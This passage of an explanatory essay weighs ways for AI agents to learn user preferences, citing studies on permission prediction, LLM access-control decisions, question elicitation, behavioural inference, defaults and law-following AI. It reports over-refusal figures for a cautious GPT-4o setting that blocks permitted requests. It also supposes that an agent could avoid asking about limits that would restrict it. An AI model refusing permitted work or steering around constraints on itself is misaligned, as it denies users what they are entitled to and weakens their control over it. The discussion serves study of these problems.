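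Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and people sometimes chose badly. When participants mistakenly thought a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that learns from these choices will treat the mistakes as preferences. The model also did worst on payment details, where errors could be expensive. It predicted only 59% of those decisions correctly, compared with all of the decisions about hobbies. When it was wrong about payment details, it usually withheld data that the person would have shared. That is safer than sharing data the person would have withheld, but the agent would then have to ask anyway.

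People who don't resemble others get less from such a system. One participant shared data freely for travel and health but refused to share it for shopping and finance, and the model was right about that person only 49% of the time.

With learned permissions, software can enforce each prediction, but nobody can check it against anything the user wrote. The user's consent is also weaker, because she agreed to some earlier requests and the system extended that agreement to a new one. If it shares her passport with the wrong company, she can fairly say she never allowed it. She should still decide explicitly about payment details, identity documents and any kind of data the system hasn't handled for her before.

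### A few sentences for a model to interpret

Users could also describe their preferences in ordinary language and leave the individual decisions to a model. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on phone app permissions with 307 participants. They typically spent about eight minutes describing how they felt about privacy. Together they then made 14,682 decisions, such as whether an app could use their location, and the researchers compared these with the decisions of several models.

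The statements raised GPT-4o's average agreement with individual participants only from 66.5% to 70.4%. The effect varied widely between people, from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33 across the two models tested this way. Agreement rose most for people with strong, consistent views, including one who wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." It often fell when people's decisions contradicted what they had written.

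A statement can also lead a model to make less safe decisions. The study included six requests that the researchers thought an expert would refuse, because the app had no good reason to make them. A model from Mistral wrongly allowed 15% of these without the statements and 24% with them. But GPT-4o's rate fell from 17% to 13%.

The participants may not have been right every time a model disagreed with them. When Groschupp and colleagues showed them some of these disagreements along with the model's explanation, participants accepted the model's decision in 49% of cases. They accepted it in 60% of cases where they had allowed something the model refused, but in only 27% of cases where they had refused something the model allowed. The model may have caught careless answers, or its explanations may just have been persuasive. If people change their minds whenever a model gives a good reason,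 their agreement is weak evidence that the model had correctly inferred what they wanted.

The researchers also tried a setting in which GPT-4o approved a request only when it was completely confident. It then decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything the participant had refused, but in 29% of its decisions it refused something the participant would have allowed. Such a refusal is a nuisance in a phone app, but if it stops an agent halfway through booking a trip, the user could end up with a flight and no hotel.

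The user of such a system has at least stated a preference in her own words, which gives her more say than prediction from her past choices would. But those words aren't machine-checkable, and if they are vague, it is hard to tell afterwards whether she or the model was at fault. The agent still has to ask her when her statement doesn't cover a request or conflicts with what she usually does.

### Asking questions instead

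A user who wouldn't write a specification may still answer questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this approach called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A model asks the user questions it has generated or shows her difficult cases, then uses her answers to predict her decisions in new cases. The experiments ranged from which email addresses a website should accept to when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews were often more informative than user-written instructions, and participants found them no more tiring than writing.

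The agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from real programming tasks and let coding agents question a simulated user who knew them. Agents did much better when they asked, but they had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. Newer models may be better at this. Real users may still leave some questions unanswered, unlike the simulated user, because they are asleep or tired of being interrupted.

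Questions from the agent preserve consent better than the other substitutes, because the user makes the decision herself. Her answers can also become fields that software checks. If the agent asks "Does the $500 include hotel fees?", her "yes" can go straight into the budget rule. But the agent chooses the questions, so it can overlook a gap such as the hotel fees or avoid asking about a limit that would restrict it.

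### Inferring wishes from behaviour

An agent could also infer what its user wants from what she does, without asking. Suppose the traveller pays $310 for a noon flight when a 5 a.m. flight costs $250. If she saw both, and they differed only in price and departure time, then avoiding the early start is worth at least $60 to her, but the agent can't tell whether it is worth $61 or $600. If she never noticed the cheaper flight, her choice is no evidence of how she feels about early starts.

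*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that with most kinds of data, several different sets of preferences fit a person's behaviour equally well, however much of it one observes. Preferences learned from behaviour also depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and they are usually in a form that nobody can read.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses part of this problem by treating the person and the AI as players in a game who want the same outcome, although only the person knows what it is. The AI therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction instead of acting on its first guess. But the AI still needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to what the person wants, so most of the difficulties remain.

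Of the substitutes for a written specification, having the agent infer what the user wants loses the most benefits. The user may not know that the agent is drawing conclusions about her, and she has no statement to correct. The agent can reasonably rely on inference for small, reversible choices, such as which seat to suggest. For anything expensive or permanent, it should tell her what it has inferred and get her agreement. She also has to tell the agent when she wants to change a habit.

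### Defaults and existing law

Experts can set rules in advance for people who never set their own. This works well where the right answer is the same for almost everyone. Participants in the phone study refused the six unjustified requests only 55% of the time, so a default of "deny" would have protected them better than their own judgement did.

But the experts' answers covered fewer than half of the situations. Groschupp and colleagues described 27 in detail and thought 12 had a clearly right answer. The other 15 concerned optional features, and more than three-quarters of participants agreed on only four of them. A single default for each of the remaining 11 would go against what many people want.

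A default can be fully machine-checkable, and it is clear which company chose it. But leaving a default in place does not show that a user consented to it, because the user may never have seen it. The company may also choose a default that suits its business. Users need an easy way to change defaults, and the agent should ask before doing something that a default permits but people disagree about.

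Legislatures have already written a much larger set of rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey a broad range of laws and refuse instructions to break them. Law has advantages as a specification because elected bodies can change it, courts can settle disputes about it, and nobody has to persuade users to write it.

Engineers might be able to turn some driving rules into a formal specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a "rulebook" for self-driving cars in which some rules take priority over others, so a car could cross a solid line if that was the only way to avoid hitting a cyclist. Rules about speed limits and lane markings suit this approach because sensors can measure a car's speed and its position in the lane.

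Software can't check compliance with much of the law. It can't calculate whether someone took "reasonable care", for example, and courts often decide what such words require only after something has gone wrong. An agent would have to rely on a model's interpretation, so the result would be no more machine-checkable than a company's constitution. Agents also act across borders, where the rules may conflict.

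Law is also too permissive to replace a personal specification. A 5 a.m. flight is legal, and so is a hotel that costs twice what the traveller wanted to pay. In many cases, what the law allows depends on what the person agreed to, as it does under California's rules on opt-out signals.
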